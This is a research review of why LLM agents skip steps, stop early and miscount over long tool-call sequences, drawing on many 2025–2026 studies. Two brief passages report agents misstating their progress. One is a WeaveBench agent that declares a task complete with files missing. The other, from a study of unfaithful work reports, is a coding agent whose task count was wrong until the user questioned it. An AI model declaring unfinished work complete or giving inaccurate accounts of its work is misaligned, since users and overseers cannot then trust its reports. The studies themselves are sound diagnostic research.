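### The jump from round 39 to round 48

In seven long runs, the agent computing MD5 went straight from round 39 to round 48 and then completed the remaining rounds. A couple of runs also left out rounds 24 to 31. MD5 changes the formula for its function f every sixteen rounds, and both gaps cover exactly the second half of a sixteen-round block. Pai and Xian suggest that the model "rounds off" the block, and that the jump may be characteristic of this model.

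A run that omits eight rounds cannot produce the right digest, so no successful run could have contained the jump. The jump's location is informative, because if the agent lost its place at random, the gaps would start at different rounds and have different lengths.

The jump from round 39 to round 48 may also explain the run of 172 calls, which Pai and Xian describe as an early stop. The jump skips eight rounds, or 24 calls, which would reduce a run of 196 calls to 172 if the agent made every other call once. The agent may therefore have reached the last round. Pai and Xian do not make this connection, and only the trace of that run could confirm it.

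### When the harness does not return the reasoning

The largest effect came from whether the harness returned the model's reasoning to it at the next turn. gpt-oss-120b writes this reasoning separately from its visible reply. The agent could track the words through all 196 calls when the harness returned the reasoning, but success collapsed when the harness dropped it, even though the model, prompt and input were the same.

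This would be expected if the agent writes down the round and the current words in its reasoning, but having that text in the prompt was not enough. When Pai and Xian moved exactly the same text from the reasoning channel into the visible reply, everything the agent had written about its position was still in the prompt. The agent still failed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls, by repeating calls or finishing too soon.

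Pai and Xian conclude that the channel serves as the model's working memory. A simpler possibility is that reasoning always appeared in that channel during training, so the altered transcript was unfamiliar. They don't report the number of runs for either comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Some providers reject requests that contain earlier reasoning, so a developer can lose that reasoning by changing provider.

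### Workers that vote

In the hardest version of the experiment, worker models replaced all the tools, so nothing did exact arithmetic. Each worker was a fresh copy of gpt-oss-120b that received the arguments of a single call and calculated the result. The harness collected three answers per call and returned the majority value, collecting another round if there was a tie.

The workers typically erred when reducing a sum modulo 2³², for example by subtracting 2³² once instead of twice. Voting removed most of these mistakes, and the two models together produced correct digests, though Pai and Xian do not report how often. Most of the remaining failures came from the model that made the calls.

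Voting works for the arithmetic because each worker starts fresh from the same complete set of numbers. It doesn't help when the agent has lost its place, because if the agent passes the wrong word, all three workers receive it and will probably agree on a result that is correct for the wrong inputs.

### Skipping steps in a numbered procedure

The MD5 runs tested only one model on one algorithm. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, without tools, on 55,000 shorter problems. Each prompt contains two numbers and a numbered list of 5 to 95 steps. Every step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values and names the result, as in "Step 4: S6 = S5 * S3". The model must write out each value and then the final answer.

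As the procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of correct first answers fell from 63% to 20%. To locate the errors, Panda and colleagues checked the values written by the ten models that usually showed their steps. They counted a step as correct if it followed from the model's own earlier values, so one early mistake did not make all the later steps count as wrong. The correct prefix, the share of steps before the first error, fell from 88.8% to 28.4%.

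State-tracking errors, in which a model used the wrong value, swapped two values or skipped a step, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors, though plain arithmetic errors remained the most common.

The models skipped steps even though every step and every result had a number. A skipped step was the first error in 0.2% of the checked outputs from Magistral-Small and 17.8% of those from Sarvam-30B, which also broke off early in another 12.9%. Models sometimes numbered steps they hadn't done, too. Among outputs with a numbered line for every step, 8.8% gave values for fewer than half of the steps, often because the model had copied out the procedure without doing the calculations.

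Larger models did much better on the easier problems. On two problem types for which Panda and colleagues had outputs from all the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 got every step right in 99.3% of its outputs and Kimi-K2.5 in 97.5%, compared with between 31% and 67% for the ten models above. Panda and colleagues did not test commercial frontier models and do not claim that the results carry over to tool use.

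### Skipped statements and wrong exits in simulated code

Predicting what a program will output requires similar bookkeeping. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models from that year on 427 Python programs, which they had to work through without running them, using several inputs for each. The models were right in at least 85% of cases for every type of input. The researchers read the models' reasoning in the failed cases to find out what went wrong.

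Calculation errors were by far the most common cause, but in about 110 of some 17,000 runs on valid inputs, the model skipped statements, such as an update inside a for-loop. Claude Sonnet 4 accounted for about half of these cases and o4-mini for eight. In about 90 other cases, the model misjudged a branch or loop condition. DeepSeek-R1, for example, once ran an extra loop iteration.

A model simulating a program can lose steps in two ways. It may skip a statement but correctly continue the program, or it may execute each statement correctly but stop too soon. A tool-using agent risks stopping too soon at every turn, because a response without a tool call normally ends the run.

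### Stopping early

*Beyond State Machines* (Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a list of tool calls an agent can complete. The prompt named between 5 and 50 tools, each returning a different statistic about a mobile network, and the agent had to call them in order. Each model made 30 attempts at each length. Two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, already failed often at 20 calls. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is better at tool use, was nearly perfect up to 30 calls but much worse at 50.

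As the lists grew longer, most failures were premature stops, in which the agent made the first calls correctly and in order and then ended the run. The classification has no separate category for calls skipped in the middle, so it may undercount them.

Newer models also stop early on much larger tasks. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built simulated business tasks of varying size, such as arranging shipments or publishing linked documents. They measured size by the total length of the tool calls and results in a successful run. Five models completed 90.4% of the individual goals on average in the smallest tasks, which ran up to about 65,000 tokens, and 46.8% in the largest, which ran between half a million and a million.

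Liu and colleagues then looked at the failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer. On the smallest tasks, 2.4% of these runs ended with less than a quarter of the goals completed and more than half of the permitted tool calls unused, compared with 54.0% on the largest tasks. A small, constant chance of stopping at each turn could produce this rise, because longer tasks have more turns.

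GPT-5.6 Sol completed 51.4% of the smallest tasks in full but only 1.9% of the largest, while Grok 4.6 fell from 90.0% to 52.4%. In the document-publishing environment, Grok 4.6 completed all 30 of the largest tasks.

A shortened transcript does not explain most of these stops. In comparable groups of tasks, agents whose context was never compressed completed 37.0% of the goals, compared with 71.3% for agents whose context was compressed. Compression probably did not cause the higher rate, because agents that stopped early never got far enough to need it. They still had their full transcript when they stopped.

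Agents can also leave work unfinished because they haven't worked out what to do next. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) had 14 models act for simulated patients who needed something from insurers, clinics and suppliers. In 1,053 of 1,974 runs, at least one required outcome was missing at the end, although every model used fewer than the permitted 150 actions on average. After each action, the harness gave the agent an updated file of the facts it had found and the results of its actions. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a working route through each case, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. These agents had mostly failed to discover what to do next. That explanation doesn't apply to a job like the invoice one, where the list is in the prompt.

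### What causes the skips

Writing down an agent's position in a task seems to help only if the model uses that record to choose the next step. The closest test is the reasoning-channel result, which only partly supports the idea that agents skip steps because their position isn't written down. Removing the reasoning ruined the runs, but so did moving the same text to another visible place. Numbering the steps in a procedure also did not stop models from skipping them.

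Agents may also confuse steps that look alike. MD5's rounds are nearly identical, and the recurring jump falls within a block of rounds that share a formula. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of small models as they make a similar mistake. The task lists up to 50 people, each of whom either flips a coin or leaves it alone, and the model must go through the list in sequence to work out which side of the coin ends up on top. With 50 people, Qwen2.5-7B recalled the wrong name in 78.6% of its errors.

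When the model wrote a wrong name, the right one was usually among its leading candidates. Li and colleagues found a few attention heads that favoured the wrong name. Switching off one of them raised the probability of the right name by about 0.6 on average. The model had the information about its place, but a competing signal outweighed it. The newer Qwen3-8B solved 98.7% of these problems, so this weakness may be limited to older small models.

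None of these experiments compared similar steps with distinct ones while keeping everything else the same, so the role of similarity remains untested. Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents in the network test stopped early even though every step called a different tool.

The remaining explanation is that agents skip steps because they are inclined to finish. In one run from *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, GPT-5.5 had to play a word game and hand in six files. After 30 steps it considered an incomplete submission and concluded that "maybe it's better than not submitting at all". It wrote a report that listed the screenshots and the game log as missing, then declared the task complete with about 160 steps left. *WeaveBench* attributes this to the list of required files dropping out of the model's attention. That is hard to reconcile with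 the report, which named the missing items and so shows that the agent had not lost its place when it stopped.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) reports a small experiment that started agents partway through unfinished work and compared four ways of deciding when to end a run, with the same model settings, prompt and tools. When agents met new kinds of faults, they stopped without justification in 6 of 18 cases under an ordinary controller and in none of 18 under a rule that tied stopping to evidence of completion. The number of properly completed runs was almost the same, at 30 and 31 of 36, so the stricter rule prevented early stops without getting much more of the work done.

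## Why agents miscount

An agent can keep a running count, adding one after each item, or count the whole list once the work is done. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent's count of pending tasks jumped from 6 to 14, and the user asked why. The agent listed the directory, found six existing files and four new ones, for a total of ten, and corrected its record. It could have reached 14 by adding the four new files twice or by miscounting the files, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

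Errors behave differently in the two methods. Let c_t be the counter after item t, and e_t the slip at that item, which is 0 if the agent adds one correctly. Then:

```
c_t = c_(t−1) + 1 + e_t
c_n = n + e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n
```

If the agent in the invoice job writes "three done" after D, the fourth invoice, it will write "four done" after E and finish with seven instead of eight, unless a second slip cancels the first. An agent that counts only at the end can't carry an earlier miscount forward, but it has to count the whole list, which gets harder as the list grows.

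### The ledger experiment

Serval's ledger test is the most detailed study of a counter that a model carries from step to step. Qwen3-8B processes 400 records one at a time. For each new record, it writes the counter, the code and the sum, and copies a random token from the record, which confirms that it is still reading its input. Duplicates appear 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps after the original, and the model still writes the counter when it flags one. Its earlier lines, including any errors, stay in its history.

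Serval separately scores duplicate recognition, local processing (copying the code and adding the integers) and the counter. Each has its own hazard, which is the probability of an error at a given step in a run with no earlier error of that kind. Over 20 runs, the hazard for duplicate recognition was 0.0019 in the first 200 steps (7 first errors in 3,713 steps) and 0.011 afterwards (12 in 1,063). Another 20 runs on a second machine gave almost the same figures. The hazard for local processing stayed between 0.0037 and 0.0049, although the data are also consistent with a moderate increase. The counter was never wrong on either machine.

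The late recognition errors were of two kinds. The model missed some duplicates from far back, 20 of 80 at a distance of 150 steps and 8 of 80 at 300, while its misses at distances of 5 and 40 did not increase. It also flagged new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 new records before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards. An agent that missed a duplicate would repeat an operation, and one that mistook new work for a duplicate would skip it. Serval does not show whether elapsed steps, a longer text or the number of stored codes caused the increase, since all three grow together.

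### Text that breaks the counter

Serval then inserted extra text before each record but did not keep it in the history, so the prompts grew only a little. A block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes raised the median prompt at step 100 from about 5,860 tokens to 6,670. The counter still failed in all 20 runs on each machine and rarely recovered, and about two thirds of all lines had a wrong counter. Any effect on local processing was too small to detect.

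Relevant text also made the counter fail. When Serval listed the codes that had already appeared, recognition errors fell to about a quarter of their usual rate on one machine, but the counter failed in all 20 runs. In most of them, the first failure was a missed increment. Repeating the task rules before each record made the counter fail in 6 of 8 runs, and in all 8 the model made a recognition error within the first 25 steps. Adding a list of finished items to an agent's prompt could therefore reduce recognition errors but cause the agent to miscount.

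To test what the counter depends on, Serval added 10 to it in the line the model had just written, shortly after step 100, and changed nothing else in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the counter was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model evidently continued from the last value instead of recounting the lines. Serval notes that the task had asked the model to carry the previous value forward, so the result doesn't establish which mechanism produced this behaviour.

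Another 20 runs included the same falsified line, with an exact reminder, "last valid counter = N", before each later message. In every run, the counter was correct again within two steps. Serval then tested the reminder against the irrelevant text over 200 steps.

| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong counter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
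| Irrelevant block and exact reminder | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant block and neutral text of the same length | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant block, with one reminder after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

The comparison with neutral text rules out added length as the reason the reminder worked. The effect may still not come from the number itself, because the reminder was also worded differently and read more like an instruction. A single reminder was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never recovered, one recovered only briefly, four recovered and later failed again, and four stayed correct to the end. The remaining run had too few steps left to judge.

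### Corrections and limits

Serval corrected the scoring after an outside review. The original program gave each line only one label, checking duplicate recognition first, then the counter, then local processing. Once the counter was wrong, every later line counted as a counter error, so any mistake in the sum went unrecorded. In the runs that listed earlier codes, this hid 38 of 43 local-processing errors on one machine. The list had therefore seemed to improve local processing (p = 0.0002), but the improvement disappeared when Serval scored each part separately (p = 0.71).

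Serval also withdrew a claim, made in an early draft, that content resembling the ledger made the counter fail early. The claim was based on the list of earlier codes, which caused failures at a median of step 18, against step 114 for the longer irrelevant block. Serval then tested a block with the same layout as the list but with codes that never occurred in the ledger. The counter failed in 19 of 20 runs with the list and 19 of 20 with the new block, about equally early. This comparison is too imprecise to show that the two are equivalent, but it does not support the original claim. Serval withdrew a second claim, that irrelevant text does not worsen duplicate recognition, because the data are compatible with a doubling of those errors.

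The counter was less reliable in some other sizes of the same model family, even without inserted text. It failed in 14 of 20 runs at 4 billion parameters, in none at 8 or 14 billion, and in 2 at 32 billion, where Serval had predicted no failures. All these models ran in compressed versions with reasoning switched off. The exact reminder came from a program that already had the right answer.

Increasing a counter by one may only require continuing a visible pattern. Serval contrasts this with keeping a running sum, which went wrong in earlier work, and with the MD5 agent, which lost track of which round it was on.

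### How long a list a model can count

Counting at the end fails even when the list is plain and the model has no other task. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. They increased the length step by step and defined a model's counting capacity, τ, as the point that best separates lengths at which the model is right more than half the time from lengths at which it is right less than half the time.

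Every model whose limit was found eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. Between the earliest and latest models in the sample, the median capacity rose only 1.6-fold, while the median context window grew about 80-fold.

A typical model's accuracy falls from more than 80% to less than 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as its capacity. Many wrong answers beyond that point are round numbers, and others are off by exactly 100. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, was often 100 too low with the last digit still correct. It made the same error when it had to write the number in words, so the error occurs before the model writes its final answer.

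### How the kind of item matters

The items in a real job are rarely identical, and Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, tested whether it matters what they are. Their benchmark, WhatCounts, contains lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers and symbols. No list has duplicates, a vertical bar separates the items, and the lengths run from about ten to about 600. The question is simply how many there are. For a model m, the semantic gap is the difference between its accuracy on the easiest kind of item e and on the hardest:

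```
gap(m) = max over e of Acc(m, e) − min over e of Acc(m, e)
```

The gap in accuracy between the best and worst of the six kinds of list was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The headline figure of over 40% therefore comes from o3 alone. There were only 80 lists of each kind, 20 in each of four length ranges, so some gap would be expected by chance. If a model's true accuracy were 50% on every kind, the average gap would be about 14 points. The result is convincing for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 but not for the other two.

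Some obvious explanations did not account for the accuracy gap between lists of chemical names and lists of city names. Chemical names average 41 tokens each and city names three, but when Ríos-García and colleagues matched the lists by total tokens instead of items, the gap was still more than 25 points for every model. Telling the models which separator to look for made little difference. Most models also tagged items more reliably than they counted them, which suggests that the difficulty was mainly in counting. Letting o3 reason more left its accuracy about the same and tended to widen the gap.

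Ríos-García and colleagues then gave three of the models a Python tool and a realistic reason to count. The agent had to submit the list and its exact item count to a simulated service, which checked the count against the list. The agent could make up to five tool calls, and a single line of Python would have given the right count. Accuracy rose, but the semantic gap also grew.

One possible reason is that the agent miscopied the list, which it had to copy from the prompt into its code before Python could count it. Dai and Fan tested copying separately by asking two models to reproduce a sequence in a tool call. Both models copied exactly up to a few hundred items and then made errors much like their counting errors. WhatCounts includes lists of that length, but its results don't separate miscopied lists from cases where the agent guessed instead of using Python.

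### A right count inside a wrong answer

Several studies have examined the internal values of small and medium-sized open models to find where counting fails. They mainly use linear probes, which are formulas fitted to predict the true count from a weighted sum of the values at a given point in the network. If a probe predicts well, information about the count is present at that point, whether or not the model uses it.

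Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B always answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14, and the two larger Qwen models answered correctly. In the Llama models, probes could still recover the count from most layers with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.99.

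Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to the network's late layers. Each layer of a language model contains a set of attention heads followed by a second block that transforms their output. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the leading candidate for the answer was 12 when the signal entered layer 14. It was still 12 after the attention step but became 8 after the second block. Venkatesh concluded that this block overwrites a correct count.

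The evidence supports only part of that conclusion. The leading candidate at that point was 12 for every list of eight to fifteen words, so it was already wrong at most lengths, and the block replaced it with another wrong answer. With the block switched off, the model still answered 8 for nine, ten and eleven words, and 16 for twelve and fifteen. The corresponding test worked better in Llama-3.2-3B. When Venkatesh replaced the late block's output with its average on lists of different words, the answer was within one of the correct count at all six lengths tested.

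A probe on such lists may also be detecting the length of the prompt rather than a count, because every extra "apple" makes the prompt one token longer. Dai and Fan separated the two by mixing the counted item with others. In the six open models they tested, probes could read both the count and the total length, in nearly independent directions, so a model can represent a count separately from length. However, when the models answered immediately, they were right only 10% to 48% of the time on these mixed lists, at counts they handled easily when all the items were identical.

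*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) offers a different explanation for the same symptom. Probes again recovered the count with R² above 0.99, but the direction storing the count did not line up with the directions the model's output stage uses for digits. Retraining only the output weights for the digits brought accuracy to between 61% and 100% on four tasks when the model had to choose a digit, but none of its answers were right when it wrote freely. The misalignment may therefore be real but not fully explain why a model gives a wrong count in an ordinary reply.

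### Different models, different errors

Models miscount in different ways, which suggests that their errors don't all come from one common fault. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on the same 1,300 lists, each with 3 to 15 items. On lists of common words, Qwen2.5-32B was right every time for ten items but only 5% of the time for eleven, where it usually answered 12. Its accuracy was 75% for twelve items, 25% for thirteen, 85% for fourteen and zero for fifteen. Gemma 2 27B's answers, like Qwen's, favoured even numbers. Llama 3.1 70B almost always guessed too low, and OLMo 2 32B's answers favoured a few mid-sized numbers.

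When a model answered wrongly, probes still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one late block, which corrected about 20% to 25% of the errors on odd lengths in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma. Even in Qwen the gain was doubtful, because the change fixed 84 answers and broke 182 in a wider test.

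Telling the model to write out the items before giving the number worked far better. Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma and OLMo then counted nearly every list correctly, whether its length was odd or even. A model can produce the number more easily when it has just written out the list itself.

### How written reasoning helps

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied why writing out the items helps. They hid up to 20 short records about cities in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count them. Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages across 12 models or pairs of models was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all counts and passage lengths.

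Shan and colleagues then examined Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. When these models answered immediately, some attention heads spread their attention over all the records. The internal values for neighbouring counts overlapped so much that, for Qwen, a simple classifier could identify a record's place in the sequence only 46% of the time. When the models reasoned, they listed the records one by one, and the relevant heads attended mostly to the next record. The classifier was then right 98% of the time.

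Listing the records seems to maintain an internal counter even if the model doesn't number them. To test this, Shan and colleagues copied the internal state from the end of one item in the written list to the end of the item before it. The model then usually skipped a record and continued from the later position. This happened in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma. When they copied each item's own state back instead, it happened in none of the Qwen trials and two of the Gemma trials. The copied state contains information about the record as well as its position, so the model may partly have been following the city's name. Even so, the experiment shows that a disturbed internal state can cause a skip while all the visible text is correct.

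The final count depends on the written list, not on the original passage. When Shan and colleagues erased the internal values for the records in the passage but left the list intact, Qwen's accuracy stayed at 97%. When they erased the values for the list instead, accuracy fell to 1%. A record missing from the list would therefore probably be missing from the count too.

This also explains why reasoning helps less in longer texts. If the model fails to find each record with a small probability γ, which depends on the length of the passage, its chance of counting N records correctly is roughly

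```
(1 − γ)^N ≈ 1 − Nγ
```

With five records, reasoning raised Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy from 37% to 100% in 1,000-token passages, but only from 33% to 43% in 20,000-token passages.

### Where the accounts conflict

Dai and Fan found no such benefit from reasoning. In 77 models that they could test with reasoning on and off, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although the models wrote a median of 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Dai and Fan attribute this to the items being identical letters, because a note made partway through the string doesn't identify the letter it belongs to, whereas a model can write down the name of a city and use it to find its place in the text again. Their results on another task support this explanation. When models had to follow objects through a series of swaps, reasoning raised the length they could manage in 12 of 13 models, by a median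 factor of 4.6.

The content of the reasoning must also matter, because the other negative results came from tests whose items had names. More reasoning effort did not noticeably improve o3's performance on WhatCounts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason, still had the same weakness on odd numbers in the lists of Ait Hou and colleagues. Neither test required the model to write out every item, the step that brought the other models' accuracy close to 100%.

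The studies also differ on whether the right count exists inside the model. Venkatesh, Garcia, and Ait Hou and colleagues all describe a count that is present but doesn't reach the answer, while Shan and colleagues describe a noisy one. Part of the difference comes from how they measure it. On some layers of Qwen3-8B, a probe predicted a record's position with an R² of 0.91, but for positions from 1 to 10 that still leaves a typical error of around 0.8, enough to confuse five with six.

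List length probably accounts for more of the disagreement. Venkatesh worked mainly with ten words, and Ait Hou and colleagues with at most fifteen items. Dai and Fan tested their models past the point where counting failed and found that the signal itself weakened. Probes on early layers still gave higher readings for longer lists, but the readings rose more slowly than before and were no longer exact. At the last layer, the readings fell as the true count rose. On short lists, models may therefore fail only at the output stage, while on long lists they also lose the count earlier.

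These studies agree more on the limits of probes. Dai and Fan could change the probe's reading at the last position of the prompt without changing the answer, and Shan and colleagues could not reliably steer the answer with their probe's direction either. A researcher may therefore be able to extract the right count from a network even when the model cannot.

Findings on the effect of formatting conflict. Ríos-García and colleagues saw little difference between commas, semicolons and vertical bars. Venkatesh found that any of several separators corrected Llama-3.2-3B's count of repeated words, and Dai and Fan report a frontier model that counted to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs. Findings on unfamiliar text also conflict. Scrambling the tokens inside each item generally lowered accuracy on WhatCounts, whereas all seven models tested by Ait Hou and colleagues counted random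 strings better than common words. The strings took about four times as many tokens but were easier to tell apart. Separators may matter most when the items are alike.

### From a list to a transcript

None of these experiments tests whether an agent can count the calls in its own transcript. Ait Hou and colleagues exclude multi-turn use, and the agent in WhatCounts counts a list from its prompt. Serval's test runs over 400 turns, but without tools. How far the results apply to agents must therefore be inferred.

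The invoice job most resembles the task of Shan and colleagues, because the calls have different arguments and other text between them. An agent that reports the number of finished invoices without listing them first would be giving the kind of immediate answer that got worse with every added record. An agent that writes out A to H first should do better. Ait Hou and colleagues provide a little direct evidence that the problem persists when tools are involved. When they asked for the number of arguments the model would pass to a tool, instead of the number of items in brackets, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma still preferred even numbers.

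A row of identical calls, such as pressing the same button eight times, is closer to the strings of Dai and Fan, but an agent can write the new count after each press, next to the call it refers to. Nobody can do that with a string that is already complete. In Codex, each call also carries its own identifying label. Serval's results suggest that a running count could stay accurate for hundreds of steps, but also that intervening text, which includes every observation in a transcript, could disrupt it. Serval's inserted blocks disappeared after each step, while observations normally stay, and no test has established which disrupts a count more.

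Failed calls add a difficulty that most of these lists don't have. If seven lookups succeed and one returns an error, the right count is seven. Venkatesh tested something similar by replacing the fifth of ten apples with a banana and asking for the number of apples. All five models answered wrong, including the two that could count ten apples correctly. These models are tiny by current standards, and an error message is easier to notice than a banana, but the test shows that counting identical items and noticing an exception are separate abilities.

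Counting capacity may also be related to how well models handle long tasks. Dai and Fan searched 66 public benchmarks and found one whose correlation with counting capacity remained after they accounted for a model's general ability. This benchmark, from the research organization METR, measures how long a task a model can complete. The partial correlation was 0.74 across 24 models, and it holds up after correcting for the number of benchmarks searched. Dai and Fan don't claim that an agent needs to count well to finish long tasks.

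An agent with a code tool can often avoid counting items itself. The coding agent that had reported 14 pending tasks got the right number by listing a directory, because each task was a file its tools could read. An agent's own past calls are usually not available as files, so a program can count them only if the harness exposes its log or the agent first copies them out correctly.

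## What a longer loop does to accuracy, and what reasoning before each call changes

The longer the list, the more chances an agent has to repeat, skip or miscount. The simplest estimate assumes that each step succeeds independently with the same probability p, and that the agent never repairs an error. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. For the 196 calls of the MD5 job, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the share of error-free runs from 14% to 82%.

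Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H at which the chance of success has dropped to s:

```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
H ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)    for s = 0.5 and p close to 1
```

An agent that errs on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one that errs on 0.1% has the same chance of completing 693. The second agent can therefore manage a list ten times as long, though a test of single steps would show only a small difference in accuracy, 99.9% against 99%.

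The arithmetic is sound, but none of the three assumptions fully holds for language models.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant, using a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns an integer between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn the user names one word, and the model must look up its value, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

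Task accuracy is the share of runs with no error up to a given turn. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model correctly updates its own previous total at that turn, even if that total was wrong, so one early error doesn't make every later turn count as an error.

Seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did the task without reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect in the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If the per-turn accuracy p were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that many failures, which is well below the first-turn accuracy. Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, so p was not constant.

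The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, and it declined fastest when they had to look up the numbers as well. Serval's counter, which stayed correct for 400 steps, required neither a lookup nor two-digit arithmetic.

### Self-conditioning

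Turn accuracy could fall because the transcript gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when the history contained only correct replies, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. This effect is called self-conditioning, where models tend to make more errors when the transcript already contains their own errors.

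Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy fell as the share of wrong replies in the history rose, so greater size did not remove self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a series of wrong totals with another wrong total. Gumaan measured a related but different effect, in which the model repeats a failed call by copying a particular string. With a running total, the right answer changes at every turn, so the model has no string to copy. The artificial errors may also have confused the models about what the task was, which their own, rarer errors might not do.

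Self-conditioning affects the p^n argument less than it seems to, because the formula gives the probability of a run with no errors, and the model has no errors to condition on until it makes the first one. Self-conditioning explains why a run keeps producing new errors after the first, and so why errors within a run are not independent, but it can't explain why more than half of Qwen3-32B's runs contained an error within 15 turns.

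The effect also depends on the prompt. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on 36-turn dialogues, with either the model's own replies or the correct ones in the history. With short, light prompts, the replies were equally good with either history. With an over-specified prompt, the replies became less and less similar to the reference answers within ten turns when the history contained the model's own replies, but the similarity stayed level when it contained the correct ones. Once a model had answered with a bare acknowledgement, it became more likely to do so again.

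The evidence for agents that use tools is less direct. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They found this in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping). These agents may be conditioning on their errors, but they may also lack a record of what they did or have no better idea.

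### Whether an agent repairs its errors

The p^n formula treats a run as failed after one error. This is nearly accurate for a running total, because an uncorrected error stays in every later total. Serval's counter also carried the error forward after the researcher raised it by ten.

Sinha and colleagues asked models to check their previous total before each update. The Gemma3 models, which wrote out their steps, became more accurate at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 models barely improved with reasoning switched on, and often made mistakes in the check itself.

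Training on corrections has not solved this either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into worked solutions and trained models to notice and correct them. Performance hardly improved, even on simple tasks, and a model that noticed its own error often repeated it. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to differences between the inserted errors and the models' own. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes self-correction without outside feedback as unreliable and sometimes harmful.

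Agents get outside feedback, since every tool call returns an observation. An error message or a directory listing can contradict a wrong belief, as it did for the coding agent that recounted its pending tasks. Agents can also repair some errors. An agent that has skipped invoice F can still look it up before it answers, and a repeated lookup does no harm if the agent adds the amount only once. For a job like this, p^n overstates the effect of a single error.

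Another remedy is to keep old errors out of the prompt. Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, and keeping fewer turns helped more. This works because the task requires only the latest total, but an agent that has to know which items it has finished needs more than that.

### What reasoning did to the running sum

With reasoning switched on, earlier errors no longer made Qwen3 models less accurate. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the earlier replies was wrong, even when all of them were. The harness removed the reasoning from earlier replies, leaving only the totals.

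Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, may have weakened the models' tendency to continue text in the most likely way. Or the models may have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Gemma3 models still conditioned on errors when they wrote out their steps, so writing out steps doesn't always prevent this. But the Gemma3 transcripts had to keep the written steps from earlier turns, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

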